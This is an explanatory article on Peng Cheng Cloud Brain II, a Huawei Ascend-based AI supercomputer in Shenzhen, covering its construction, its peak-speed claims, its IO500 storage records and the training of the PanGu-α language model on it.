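# Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II: the Ascend-based AI supercomputer in Shenzhen

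## How the machine was planned and built, 2018 to 2020

Peng Cheng Cloud Brain II (鹏城云脑II) is a supercomputer in Shenzhen for training neural networks. Peng Cheng Laboratory, the government research institute which owns the machine, built it with the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 and 2020, using 4,096 of Huawei's Ascend 910 chips. At the time, most large neural networks were trained on American chips, chiefly NVIDIA's and Google's, so Cloud Brain II was an early test of whether a Chinese design could do the same work at scale.

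The laboratory and Huawei set a target of 1,000 petaFLOPS, or one exaFLOPS, which is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. The target was for half-precision arithmetic, which uses 16-bit numbers with only about three significant decimal digits. Neural networks tolerate this low precision but most scientific simulations don't, which limits what the machine's headline figure can be compared with.

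### The laboratory and its first Cloud Brain

The governments of Guangdong province and Shenzhen city set up the laboratory in 2018, according to *Peng Cheng Lab (鹏城实验室)*, a profile by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. The laboratory's founding director is Gao Wen, a computer scientist known for his work on video coding. Its main research areas are network communications, AI and cybersecurity, according to the Shenzhen Science and Technology Innovation Commission's *国际招标公告* (2019), a tender notice for the laboratory's new campus. The central government is also involved. In *鹏城实验室与高校联合培养博士研究生国家专项计划*, a notice to doctoral applicants, the laboratory says the central authorities approved it, and the Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *深圳市2026年重大项目清单*, a list of the city's major projects, lists it as Peng Cheng National Laboratory.

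News reports of Cloud Brain II's launch and construction give neither its price nor its funder. Public funding seems likely, given who founded the laboratory and that the city's public works bureau ran the tender for the campus. That tender put the design fee at 36.7 million yuan, but the fee covers architects' work on buildings and does not indicate the cost of the computer.

The laboratory already had a smaller system, known simply as Cloud Brain, which more than 300 Chinese and foreign researchers had used by late 2019. Its capacity was apparently about 20 petaFLOPS, judging from two reports. Global Times' *Huawei and PCL jointly push AI one step further* (2019) put the capacity of "Peng Cheng Cloud Brain" at 100 petaFLOPS, with 1,000 planned for the following year. *Huawei achieves AI breakthrough* (Chai and Ma, 2019) reported that Gao expected the first stage of the upgrade to multiply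 capacity by five and the next year's work to multiply it by another ten. Counting back from 1,000 gives 100 petaFLOPS after the first stage and about 20 before it. A starting capacity of 100 would lead to 5,000, a figure that appears in none of the announcements.

The launch reports do not identify the old system's chips either. They were most likely NVIDIA V100s, a standard AI processor of those years. *AIPerf* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the laboratory, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describes tests of a new benchmark on two large clusters, one with Ascend 910s and the other with V100s and Intel processors. The paper does not identify the V100 cluster as Cloud Brain, so the old system's use of V100s remains an inference. NVIDIA (2017) rated the V100 at up to 125 teraFLOPS (0.125 petaFLOPS) for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. At that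 rate, a 20-petaFLOPS system would have about 160 chips.

### From launch to trial operation

In September 2019 Huawei introduced the Atlas 900, a cluster whose servers combine Ascend chips with the Kunpeng 920, Huawei's Arm-based general-purpose processor. Huawei called it the world's fastest AI training cluster because it had trained ResNet, a standard image classifier, in 59.8 seconds, ten seconds faster than the previous record. On 29 November Huawei and the laboratory launched Phase 1 of Cloud Brain II on Atlas 900 hardware.

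Huawei had its own reasons to want this customer. The US government had blacklisted the company and restricted American firms from supplying it, and Huawei was hurrying to replace their components. Hou Jinlong, the head of its cloud and AI business, had an alternative to Intel and NVIDIA in mind when he said at the launch, "We hope to offer the world a new choice" (Chen, 2019, *Huawei eyes building world’s largest AI computing platform*).

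The two partners launched Phase 1 in November 2019 with a capacity of 100 petaFLOPS. At 256 teraFLOPS per Ascend 910, that needs about 390 chips, or fewer if the old machine supplied part of the total. It is less than half the 256 petaFLOPS of the smallest Atlas 900 configuration in Huawei's product specification, *Atlas 900 Computing Cluster (model 9000)*.

Most of the building work took place in the summer and autumn of 2020. Midea, the appliance maker that supplied the cooling plant, said in its publicity that it began an intensive design effort at the Dragon Boat Festival on 25 June and finished in 25 days a job that would take others at least 45 (Midea, 2020). It also described three chillers with a combined capacity of 2,100 refrigeration tons, enough to remove about 7.4 megawatts of heat, and a separate liquid-cooling system on the floor above. The data centre had to keep its power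 usage effectiveness below 1.25, meaning that cooling and other overheads had to use less than a quarter as much electricity as the computers.

On 15 September 2020 the project moved into the Shibilong Industrial Park in Nanshan District, where it occupies 3,011 square metres. The laboratory's campus there was not due to open until 2023. Ren Jingfei, deputy chief of the laboratory's AI research centre, said that tests would start in October and that the laboratory would deploy four Atlas 900 clusters to reach 1,000 petaFLOPS (Shenzhen Daily, *Cloud Brain II to start computing test*, 2020). Trial operation began that October. By 19 November the machine led the IO500, a ranking of storage systems (Shenzhen Daily, *Pengcheng Cloud Brain II tops rankings*, 2020).

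### What a training cluster does

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. For each example, the computer runs the network forwards to get an output, measures the error, then works backwards to find how each weight should change. For ResNet-50, a common version of the image classifier, Ren and colleagues counted 7.8 billion operations per image going forwards and 15.2 billion going back, nearly all of them multiplications and additions. One pass through the 1.28 million images in ImageNet, the usual training collection, takes about 30 million billion operations, and a full training run takes dozens of passes.

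A single chip that sustained 256 teraFLOPS would need nearly two minutes per pass, and 4,096 of them would need less than three hundredths of a second. No cluster comes close to the second figure, because the chips must keep exchanging results. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the neural network and works on its own share of the images. At the end of every step, the cluster adds up the weight changes from all the chips and sends the total back to each one. The next step can't begin until this is done, so one slow link can hold up thousands of chips.

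Storage can also leave chips idle, because all the servers read training data at once and a chip can't work until its data arrives. Ren and colleagues saw this on their V100 cluster, where chip use dropped between stages of training while the servers loaded data and prepared the next network.

### From chip to cluster

Gao laid out the design in a set of slides, *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System*, which he compiled no earlier than June 2021. The design starts with the Ascend 910, a chip rated at 256 teraFLOPS in half precision. Gao describes this as twice the V100's rating, which agrees with NVIDIA's figure.

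Nearly all of that speed comes from units that multiply small fixed-size blocks of numbers. Each of the chip's 32 cores contains one, plus slower units for everything else, as Xue, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ascend to Science*, a study from the laboratory itself. The block multipliers account for the 256 teraFLOPS, while the slower units reach about 2 teraFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic. The chip therefore suits neural networks, which consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, much better than work with irregular calculations. Each chip has 32 gigabytes of fast memory.

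Each server has eight Ascend AI chips and four Kunpeng 920 general-purpose processors. Gao says the four Kunpengs replace two x86 (Intel-type) processors and balance the server better. The general-purpose processors prepare data and hand out work, and two may be too slow to keep eight AI chips supplied. Ren and colleagues mention only two processors per server, but they also had 191 processor cores available on each server. Two 64-core Kunpeng 920s would supply only 128, so Gao's figure of four must be right. Huawei also sold a server with this mix of chips under the name Atlas 800 (model 9000), and a university cluster in Frankfurt has one, which appears in *Computational Performance and Energy Efficiency of ARM based HPC servers* (2024).

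The laboratory made its larger changes to the network. It increased the speed of the two links that carry data to each server from 25 to 100 gigabits per second each. In theory, this cut the time needed to deliver a terabyte of training data from 160 seconds to 40.

It also raised what Gao calls the convergence ratio between clusters from 0.5 to 1.0. The ratio compares the bandwidth leading out of a group of servers with the bandwidth those servers can fill. For example, 32 servers that can each send 100 gigabits per second can fill 3,200 in total. At a ratio of 0.5, the links out of the group carry only 1,600, so each server gets half speed when all of them send data to other groups at once. At 1.0, they can all send at full speed. Ordinary data centres often accept the lower ratio because their servers rarely all send data at once, but servers training a model do so at every step. The improvement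 took 48 more switches and 4,096 optical modules, and it joined all 512 servers in one network with a delay of about two microseconds. Without it, the four Atlas 900 clusters would have been much less useful for a single large job than their combined chip count suggests.

Sources disagree on the type of network. Ren and colleagues list InfiniBand, a specialised supercomputer network, while Huawei specifies RoCE, a way for machines to read each other's memory directly over Ethernet. Gao lists an Ethernet switch model, which supports Huawei's version.

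The machine has 64 petabytes (64 million gigabytes) of storage. That is 800 times the 80 terabytes of raw text that the laboratory later collected for its large language model, PanGu-α.

### Checking the exaFLOPS

The capacity sum is short:

512 servers × 8 chips = 4,096 chips

4,096 chips × 256 teraFLOPS = 1,048,576 teraFLOPS ≈ 1.05 exaFLOPS

The four Atlas 900 clusters are consistent with the sum above if they were the smallest in Huawei's range, which runs from 256 to 1,024 petaFLOPS per cluster. Four of the smallest would provide 1,024 petaFLOPS, within 3 per cent of that sum, and each would have 128 servers and 1,024 chips. Four of the largest would have been four times as powerful as the machine in Gao's slides.

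These figures are peak speeds, which the machine would reach only if every multiplier in every chip were always busy. Ren and colleagues measured 194.53 petaFLOPS, less than a fifth of the peak, on 512 servers with 4,096 Ascend 910s, a configuration that matches Cloud Brain II's. Their benchmark searches for good neural network designs and trains them, and time spent loading data lowers the score, so a well-tuned training run on a single model could do better.

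### Why it does not compare with a TOP500 score

The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on High Performance Linpack, which solves a large system of linear equations using double-precision (64-bit) numbers, accurate to about 16 decimal digits. A TOP500 score is also measured, while the 1.05 exaFLOPS figure is theoretical.

The change of precision alone makes a large difference to a machine's rated speed. NVIDIA rated the V100 at 125 teraFLOPS for neural-network arithmetic and 7.8 in double precision, a ratio of 16 to 1, so a V100 cluster rated at 1,000 petaFLOPS for neural-network arithmetic would have about 62 in double precision. The gap is wider for Cloud Brain II. In their work on Ascend chips, Xue and colleagues had to move 64-bit steps to the Kunpeng processors, so a Linpack run on the machine would rely on its 2,048 Kunpengs, and the Ascends would contribute little or nothing.

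*SAKURAONE* (2025), a paper on a Japanese AI cluster, calls double-precision tests "less representative of AI workloads", and a poor Linpack score would not have meant that Cloud Brain II was bad at training AI models. A newer test, which Jack Dongarra and Piotr Luszczek describe in *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (2025), does not require 64-bit arithmetic throughout. The machine does most of the calculation in low precision and then refines the answer to full accuracy, so the scores are not comparable with ordinary Linpack scores.

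Press coverage in 2020 blurred the distinction. Shenzhen Daily ended its September article by noting that the US, China, Japan and the EU were racing to build the first "exascale" computer, with more than 1,000 petaFLOPS. Cloud Brain II was not part of that race, which was for double-precision performance.

### Was it the world's largest?

In September 2020, a month before the machine started its tests, the same article called Cloud Brain II "the world's largest" AI computing platform. In November 2019, Gao had said he believed the cluster would be the largest once the 2020 expansion was complete, and Huawei had spoken of helping to build the largest.

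The claim was wrong by peak half-precision speed. Xue and colleagues cite a 2021 simulation that ran on 27,900 V100 GPUs in Summit, a computer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that had been running since 2018.

| System | Chips | Peak per chip (teraFLOPS) | Total (exaFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II, 2020 | 4,096 Ascend 910 | 256 | 1.05 |
| Summit, as in the 2021 run | 27,900 V100 | 125 | 3.49 |
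| NVIDIA system in June 2021 benchmark results | 4,096 A100 | 312 | 1.28 |

The claim is at least arguable if "AI computing platform" means a machine for AI alone, since Summit was a general scientific machine. The A100 system in the table, which Gao lists among the benchmark results in his slides, was larger, but those results date from eight months after Cloud Brain II began its trials. A machine that Microsoft announced for OpenAI in May 2020 is harder to reconcile with the claim. It had 10,000 GPUs, and although Microsoft did not name the model, 10,000 V100s would come to 1.25 exaFLOPS. Cloud Brain II was certainly among the largest machines built for AI training in 2020, but probably not the largest.

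## Storage and AI benchmark rankings, 2020 to 2026

Cloud Brain II became known for its storage performance. In November 2020 it ranked first on the IO500 with almost four times the runner-up's score, and it or its successor seems to have held the overall record ever since. The laboratory also ran two AI training benchmarks, MLPerf and AIPerf, which are more relevant to the machine's purpose.

### How the IO500 works

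The IO500's organisers have published their ranking twice a year since November 2017, at the main American and European supercomputing conferences. The benchmark is a set of programs that many servers, called client nodes, run at once to read and write files as fast as possible. The files may be stored on other machines or on the client nodes themselves.

Four tests measure data speed. In the two easy ones, each process writes its own long file and then reads back a file from another node. In the two hard ones, all the processes share a single file, which they write and read in alternating blocks of 47,008 bytes. Storage software usually handles data in pages of 4,096 bytes, and 47,008 isn't a multiple of that, so neighbouring processes repeatedly need the same page. The block size comes from VPIC, an old scientific program that wrote its data this way. Glenn Lockwood, a storage architect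 who used to maintain one of the IO500's component programs, calls the hard test nonsense because real applications avoid this pattern.

Eight more tests measure metadata performance, which is the speed of file operations. In the easy group, each process creates empty files in its own folder, looks up their details and deletes them. In the hard group, all the processes work in one shared folder and also write and read 3,901 bytes in each file. A different node takes over the files at each step, so no node can rely on data already in its memory. The eighth test, find, searches all the files for a certain name, size and age.

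The score combines the twelve results with geometric means:

Bandwidth score = fourth root of the product of the four data results, in GiB (about 1.07 billion bytes) per second

Metadata score = eighth root of the product of the eight file-operation results, in thousands of operations per second

IO500 score = √(bandwidth score × metadata score)

Anyone checking the formula in LLNL's *IO500*, a guide from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, will find a sixth root for metadata, but the guide's own sample results only come out right with an eighth. For Cloud Brain III, the successor machine that leads the June 2026 list, Huawei (2026) gives a bandwidth score of 8,291.11 and a metadata score of 43,903,983.64:

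√(8,291.11 × 43,903,983.64) ≈ 603,335

Lockwood objects mainly to this last step, because the result has no physical meaning and treats a gain in file operations as equal to a gain in data speed, even though one can be much harder to achieve than the other. Doubling either half multiplies the score by 1.41. The drives and network cables soon limit data speed, while better software can make file operations many times faster on the same hardware, so a team chasing a high score will work mostly on file operations. The later results from Cloud Brain II closely fit this pattern.

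There is also a ten-node list, whose entrants must use exactly ten client nodes but may use any number of servers, according to hpc-announce's *Call For Submissions IO500 ISC21 List*. The client limit removes only part of a huge machine's advantage, because the machine can still use many servers. Cloud Brain II's 2021 entry had 50 storage servers feeding its ten clients.

### The surprise entry of November 2020

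The winning entry ran MadFS, a new file system from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Tsinghua, the laboratory and Huawei ran the test together, and the entry ranked first on both the full list, with a score of 7,043.99, and the ten-node list, with 1,129.75, according to Tsinghua University's *Storage System Team in Computer Science Department Tops IO500 World Ranking* (2020). Shenzhen Daily reported that no Chinese system had led the IO500 before.

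Intel's DAOS, an open-source storage system, scored 1,792.98. The storage news site Blocks and Files described the comparison as unbalanced, "like comparing a racing yacht with kayaks", because Intel had used only 30 servers and 52 clients. The difference in size explains most of the gap. Cloud Brain II used 255 client nodes and scored about 28 points per node, compared with about 22 for each of Intel's 82 servers and clients. The ten-node result is better evidence of how well the software performs, though that list doesn't fix the number of servers either.

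Nobody outside the project knew how MadFS worked. After speaking privately with the entrants, the IO500 committee was satisfied that the result was legitimate, but it couldn't give details. Lockwood (2020), in *SC'20 Recap*, tried to work out the design from the submission files. He converted the peak data rate of 2,209,496 MiB per second to about 73 of the 100 gigabits per second available to each node, which he called "pretty darned efficient". He also saw signs of unfinished software. MadFS reported room for zero files in some tests and for 268 trillion, all in use, in others. He guessed that it kept file details on the client nodes and the data elsewhere, which he considered reasonable for temporary files but fragile for important ones. Without more disclosure, he saw little intellectual value in the entry.

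Wang Runji (2021), a master's student on the MadFS team, made the disclosure eight months later in *THERE IS RJGG BEHIND MADFS*, a talk to a student society at Tsinghua. The team started from GekkoFS, an existing file system that wouldn't run on Cloud Brain II, and rewrote most of it in the programming language Rust. A test run on 21 October 2020 scored 213. Ten days of tuning and larger runs raised the score to 7,043.

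Most file systems keep a tree of folders, and a program looking for a file follows the tree down from the top, often with a request to a server at each level. MadFS instead stores each file's details under its full path and picks the server by hashing the path, which means using a formula to turn the text into a number. Any node can therefore calculate where a file's details are and get them with one request. MadFS also divides the file's contents into chunks and spreads them over the servers. It catches a program's file requests before they reach the operating system, which saves time on each request.

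Wang's hardware figures explain some of what puzzled Lockwood. The submission listed a 9.6-petabyte file system, which Lockwood thought unlikely because it would have meant more than 37 terabytes on each of 255 nodes. Each node has six 3.2-terabyte solid-state drives, or 19.2 terabytes, and all 512 nodes together have 9.8 petabytes, so the entry probably counted the whole machine. This total is less than a sixth of the 64 petabytes of storage in Gao's slides, and Tsinghua describes MadFS as a burst buffer, a fast temporary store. If both of each node's network links carried storage traffic, the test used about 36 per cent of the network, and Lockwood's praise for its efficiency was too generous.

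He had also noticed that the easy data tests moved 2,350,400 bytes at a time, "a really weird optimization point". That is exactly 50 times 47,008 bytes, the record size in the hard tests, and in 2021 the team used 100 times the record size. The team had most likely sized MadFS's chunks to hold a whole number of the benchmark's awkwardly sized records.

Wang openly described what the team had given up for speed. Because a file's path determines its location, renaming it means moving the data. MadFS also relaxed the rules that keep files consistent when several programs use them at once. One shortcut on his slides is to record a file's size only when a program closes it, which avoids conflicts between writers but lets two programs that are adding to the same file overwrite each other's data. He then listed DAOS's additional features, including three copies of the data and recovery from failures,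 and ended by joking that a second version of MadFS might do best to keep chasing the rankings. These trade-offs support Lockwood's view of MadFS as a store for temporary data, although he got some of the hardware wrong.

### From 7,044 to 36,850

In mid-2021 Cloud Brain II came first on both lists again. Global Times' *Supercomputer armed with Huawei AI system wins two global championships* (2021) reported that its score was nearly 20 times the runner-up's but did not give the figure, which Wang lists as 36,850. The runner-up must therefore have scored about 1,900, barely more than Intel had the previous November.

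This time the team used all 512 nodes, each running both the test programs and the storage software. Doubling the number of nodes would account for at most a twofold increase, and the rest of the fivefold rise came from software.

Some of the improvement came from changing how MadFS stored small files. It had kept every file's metadata in a database and its contents on the drive, so even a 3,901-byte file required using both. The team moved the first chunk of each file into the database. In an eight-node trial, this made file creation in the hard tests 2.8 times as fast and deletion 8.4 times as fast, and raised the total score from 573 to 703.

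The find test offered a larger gain. On a full-size run, the hard tests left about 3.5 billion files in one folder, and the standard search program could assign only one process to a folder, so extra nodes didn't help. The IO500 lets entrants supply their own search program, and the MadFS team wrote one in which every server searches its own files at the same time. It ran about 200 times as fast. Find is one of eight results under an eighth root in the metadata score, which then goes under a square root in the final score. The 200-fold gain therefore raised the machine's total by almost 40 per cent (the sixteenth root of 200 is about 1.39), although the program didn't move any data faster.

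The team spent the last weeks mostly debugging. Scores climbed from 9,683 to 17,435 as it fixed a memory leak and added nodes. Some servers were still writing to their drives after the others had finished, and a change in how MadFS handled requests to save data raised the score to 25,333. Fixing a slowdown in message handling raised it to 32,791, and running more server processes on the same nodes produced the remaining gain.

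### SuperFS and the 2023 record

CGTN (2022) reported that a system at the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan ranked first in June 2022 with a score of 3,534.42, and that Cloud Brain II ranked second. This must have been the ten-node list, because the winning score is less than a tenth of the score Cloud Brain II already had on the full list.

Cloud Brain II returned to the top of the full list in May 2023 with over 210,000 points, more than 70,000 ahead of second place, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua’s Storage Research Group takes honors on World Top 500 List* (2023). It used SuperFS, software from another group in the same department. Lu Youyou, Guo Hao, Zeng Shaoxun and colleagues say in *面向高速硬件的高性能文件系统* (2024) that SuperFS reached 5.7 times the previous system's performance on identical hardware with 60 per cent of the nodes. This ratio matches the 2021 MadFS score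 of 36,850, which multiplied by 5.7 is about 210,000.

SuperFS keeps the folder tree but makes it much quicker to search. According to the article, over 60 per cent of files in real workloads lie more than nine levels deep, so following a path one folder at a time is slow. SuperFS calculates each folder's identification number from the parent folder's number and the folder's own name. A client can therefore calculate the numbers for a whole path in advance and send all its requests at once. If one number turns out to be wrong, the client starts again from that point.

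Another difficulty is that creating a file also changes its folder. Hashing every item separately spreads the work evenly, but it can put a file and its folder on different servers, which then have to coordinate. SuperFS splits a folder's metadata in two. It stores the part that changes when someone adds a file, such as the time of the last change, on the same server as the files. It stores the part that programs need to look up paths, such as permissions, with the parent folder. Most conventional systems also write each change to a log first and lock the folder during the update. SuperFS avoids most of that overhead by making the updates in a fixed order that is safe to interrupt.

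Lu and colleagues cut the number of times the system copies data between drive and program from seven to four. SuperFS also checks the drives continuously instead of waiting for them to interrupt the processor. The article reports that SuperFS achieves over 90 per cent of the available storage bandwidth and 23 times the old metadata performance.

The record came mostly from faster metadata operations. The score is the square root of the product of data speed and metadata performance, so a 5.7-fold rise means the product grew about 32.5 times. Metadata performance grew 23-fold, which leaves a factor of only 1.4 for data speed. With 40 per cent fewer nodes, that is still about a 2.4-fold improvement per node.

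Jinan's Cheeloo-1 led that month's ten-node list with over 130,000 points, according to China Daily's *NSCCJN boasts high computing performance* (2023). With ten client nodes, it scored more than three times what 512 had managed two years earlier. Cheeloo-1 was probably also the runner-up on the full list, judging from the gap that Tsinghua reported.

### Cloud Brain III takes the record

| List | Machine | Storage software or system | Client nodes | Score | Score per client node |
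|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Cloud Brain II | MadFS | 255 | 7,044 | 28 |
| Mid-2021 | Cloud Brain II | MadFS | 512 | 36,850 | 72 |
| May 2023 | Cloud Brain II | SuperFS | about 307 | over 210,000 | about 680 |
| June 2026 | Cloud Brain III | Huawei OceanStor A800 | 664 | 603,335 | 909 |

Huawei says that the 2026 score was 2.8 times higher than the previous record, which puts that record at about 215,000. Cloud Brain II almost certainly still held the record after three years. The November 2025 lists fit this, since the best newcomer among research systems came only sixth, according to StorageNewsletter's *SC25* (2025).

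The last row of the table differs from the others because the A800 is a separate commercial storage product connected to the 664 nodes, so the node count leaves out part of the hardware behind the score. The metadata score is also hard to explain as ordinary file traffic. It equals 43.9 billion operations per second across 79,680 processes, or one every 1.8 microseconds for each process, which is about as long as a single message takes to cross Cloud Brain II's network. Caching, batched requests or a very fast find test could each produce such a score, and Huawei mentions a multi-level cache. Cloud Brain III led the research and full lists. The IO500 now ranks production systems separately, and the Chinese manufacturer Sugon (2026) came first in that ranking.

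### What the AI benchmarks add

Fast storage keeps the chips supplied with data, but training a language model requires little of that speed. At the peak rate of the 2020 run, Cloud Brain II could have read the 80 terabytes of raw text for PanGu-α in about 35 seconds, while training on text takes weeks. Large collections of small images are more demanding, as is saving a model's weights at intervals in case a server fails, but billions of file operations per second are far more than either requires.

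MLPerf Training is closer to the machine's actual use. It measures how long a system takes to train a standard neural network to a set accuracy, so fast arithmetic counts only if it produces a working model. The laboratory entered the June 2021 round, version 1.0, with ResNet-50 and with BERT, a language model from Google. Gao's slides compare the BERT time with NVIDIA's results from the previous round, which is a poor comparison because NVIDIA had new results in the June 2021 round. Times also depend heavily on how many chips each entrant uses, so a shorter time doesn't necessarily mean a better chip.

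Ren and colleagues measured 194.53 petaFLOPS on AIPerf, a benchmark that searches for better designs for image-classifying neural networks. One server proposes designs, the others train them and report their accuracy, and the search program uses those results to propose better ones. Because each server trains its own candidate and exchanges little data with the rest, the full-speed network between the four Atlas 900 clusters matters little in this test.

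The version of BERT in MLPerf has about 340 million weights and fits easily in the 32 gigabytes of memory on an Ascend 910. A model the size of PanGu-α, with 200 billion weights, needs 400 gigabytes for the weights alone at 16 bits each, and training requires more memory for working data. To train such a model, the laboratory would have to divide it among many chips and keep them synchronized for weeks. The IO500, MLPerf and AIPerf runs had not tested whether Cloud Brain II could do that.

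## Training PanGu-α on 2,048 Ascend chips, 2021

PanGu-α is a Chinese language model with 207 billion weights, usually rounded to 200 billion. Its makers announced it in April 2021, about six months after Cloud Brain II began running. Peng Cheng Laboratory led the project, although VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3* credits Huawei. The other members were Peking University and two Huawei groups, Noah's Ark Laboratory and the developers of MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training neural networks. According to Peng Cheng Laboratory's *PanGu-α Introduction*, the project's download page, the whole training run took place on Cloud Brain II. The technical report, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), mentions only a cluster of 2,048 Ascend 910s, which is half the machine.

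Zeng and colleagues wanted a Chinese model the size of GPT-3 for public research. The American company OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020 with 175 billion weights. Its training text was 92.6 per cent English, and outsiders could use it only through OpenAI's online service, which was not available in China. Maria Antoniak, a language researcher at Cornell University, told VentureBeat that "the main point of excitement is the extension of these large models to Chinese". She otherwise considered PanGu-α similar to GPT-3, with the same benefits and risks.

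Like GPT-3, PanGu-α predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. The team added one layer at the top, which uses the next token's position to predict that token from the output of the layers below. The team trained three versions, with 2.6, 13.1 and 207 billion weights.

### From 80 terabytes of text to 1.1

The largest Chinese text collections the team knew of held 100 to 300 gigabytes, too little for a model this size, so the team gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 715 gigabytes of the final corpus, and e-books supplied 299 gigabytes. The rest came from news, encyclopedias and public datasets.

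Web pages needed the most cleaning. The team removed pages with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60 per cent Chinese, then any document containing more than three of 724 "sensitive words" from a list it had compiled by hand. Two classifiers removed spam and badly written text. The usual program for finding near-duplicate documents took over eight hours to process less than 200 megabytes, so the team wrote its own, which handled 500 gigabytes in 3.5 hours. To choose between filtering rules, the team trained a small model on samples of the filtered text and kept the rules that helped the model predict good text. The cleaning ran on eight servers with ordinary processors.

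### Fitting the model into memory

Zeng and colleagues wrote that just storing the largest model takes about 750 gigabytes of memory. That is consistent with 200 billion weights at four bytes each, twice the size of 16-bit weights. The download files for the 2.6-billion-parameter model total about 10.8 gigabytes, which is also about four bytes per weight. An Ascend 910 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the largest model's weights alone would need 24 chips.

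Training takes several times more memory than storing the weights alone. Each weight has a gradient, a number used to work out which way to change the weight and by how much. The team's update rule, Adam, also keeps two running averages per weight. The weight, its gradient and the two averages take four bytes each, so the total is 16 bytes per weight, or 3.3 terabytes, which would fill the memory of more than 100 chips. The chips must also hold activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again. The team combined five techniques to fit all this in memory and still train at a reasonable speed.

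In data parallelism, copies of the model train on different data. Here, each copy is held by a group of chips. Data parallelism speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each group needs, because every group must still hold the whole model.

Operator-level parallelism splits a single calculation across several chips. A typical weight matrix in the largest PanGu-α has 16,384 rows and columns. Eight chips can each hold 2,048 columns, multiply the same input by them and produce an eighth of the output. If they split the matrix by rows instead, each chip produces a partial sum and the chips have to add their results. Either way, each chip needs only an eighth of the memory for that matrix, but the chips must exchange data within every layer, and the next calculation often has to wait for the exchange to finish.

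With pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers. They only have to pass activations forwards and gradients back at the boundaries, which is much less traffic. The drawback is waiting, since the last stage has nothing to do until the first data has gone through all the others. Pipelines normally reduce the wait by cutting each batch of text into pieces and feeding them in one after another. For 16 stages and *m* equal pieces, in the standard schedule:

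idle share of the time = 15 / (*m* + 15)

With 15 pieces the chips are idle half the time, and it takes 135 pieces to get that down to a tenth.

Optimizer parallelism removes the duplication that data parallelism creates. If 16 groups each hold a copy of the model, all 16 would normally store the same Adam averages and calculate the same updates. With optimizer parallelism, each group stores a sixteenth of the averages, updates the corresponding weights, and sends them to the other groups.

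The last technique, rematerialization, uses extra arithmetic to save memory. The chips discard most activations during the forward pass and recalculate them during the backward pass. This adds roughly one forward pass, or a third more arithmetic. The team applied the technique within each layer to limit the repeated work.

### Matching the model to the machine

Chips in the same server exchange data fastest. Links between servers in a rack are slower, and links between racks are slower again. Zeng and colleagues therefore kept the operator-level exchanges, which happen most often, among the eight chips of a server. Sixteen servers in a rack formed a pipeline, each with four of the model's 64 layers. A rack of 128 chips thus held one full copy, and 16 racks worked on different text:

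8 slices × 16 pipeline stages × 16 copies = 2,048 chips

The racks also had to exchange a lot of data, because each chip handled about 1.6 billion weights. But a chip can start sending the gradients for its last layer while it is calculating the gradients for earlier layers, so much of this traffic need not delay the calculation.

The same division shows why the optimizer also had to be split. If every number is 32-bit, the weights on each chip take about 6.5 gigabytes, the gradients another 6.5, and the Adam averages 13, for a total of 26 of the chip's 32 gigabytes. Spreading the averages over the 16 copies cuts them to 0.8 gigabytes per chip and the total to under 14, which leaves more than half the memory for activations. The real figures would be lower if the team kept some of these numbers in 16 bits.

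### What MindSpore did and what engineers still chose

MindSpore's Auto-parallel module let the team write PanGu-α almost as if for one chip and add short notes about how to divide the model, so they didn't have to write the communication between 2,048 chips into its code.

For example, an engineer can add the note ((2, 1), (1, 2)) to a matrix multiplication on four chips. MindSpore uses the first pair to cut the input into two blocks of rows and the second to cut the weights into two blocks of columns. Each chip gets a different combination of input block and weight block. Engineers also set the number of pipeline stages and assigned each layer to a stage.

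MindSpore used these notes to work out the communication needed between chips. Where a cut left partial sums on several chips, it inserted a step to add them. If one operation left its results divided in a way that the next couldn't use, MindSpore looked for the most efficient way to rearrange them. It also added the transfers between pipeline stages.

Zeng and colleagues list a program to search for the best way to divide the work among their future plans, so people had to choose the 8 × 16 × 16 layout and the cuts within each layer. Those choices require knowledge of the machine. Peng Cheng Laboratory's description of MindSpore as the industry's first framework with "fully automatic parallelism" is therefore too generous for this run. MindSpore did save the team a great deal of error-prone coding, which is a substantial help at this scale.

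### Results

The team measured all three models' perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token, on web text it had set aside. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Weights (billion) | Layers | Training text | Common Crawl's share of the training mix | Final training loss | Validation perplexity |
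|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 32 | 100 GB | 10% | 2.64 | 19.33 |
| 13.1 | 40 | 100 GB | 10% | 2.58 | 17.69 |
| 207.0 | 64 | 1 TB | 63% | 2.49 | 15.59 |

Zeng and colleagues conclude that larger PanGu-α models are better language models. Comparing the models with 2.6 and 13.1 billion weights supports this fairly well, since both were trained on the same data mix. The result for the 207-billion-weight model is harder to interpret because the validation text came from Common Crawl, which made up 63 per cent of that model's training mix and only 10 per cent of the others'. Some of its advantage probably comes from being trained on a higher proportion of similar text.

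Training loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, was still falling for all three models when the runs ended, and the team called the models under-trained. The team had cut the largest model's run from 2,048 chips to 1,024 halfway through its 260,000 steps to free the rest for other experiments.

The task scores cover only the two smaller models. The team compared its 2.6-billion-parameter model with CPM, a model of the same size from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on 16 Chinese tasks. It tested each model with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), with one, and with several (few-shot). PanGu-α did better on 11 tasks with no examples and on 12 with one. The technical report gives 14 for the few-shot test, but its scores show 13, as do Gao's slides.

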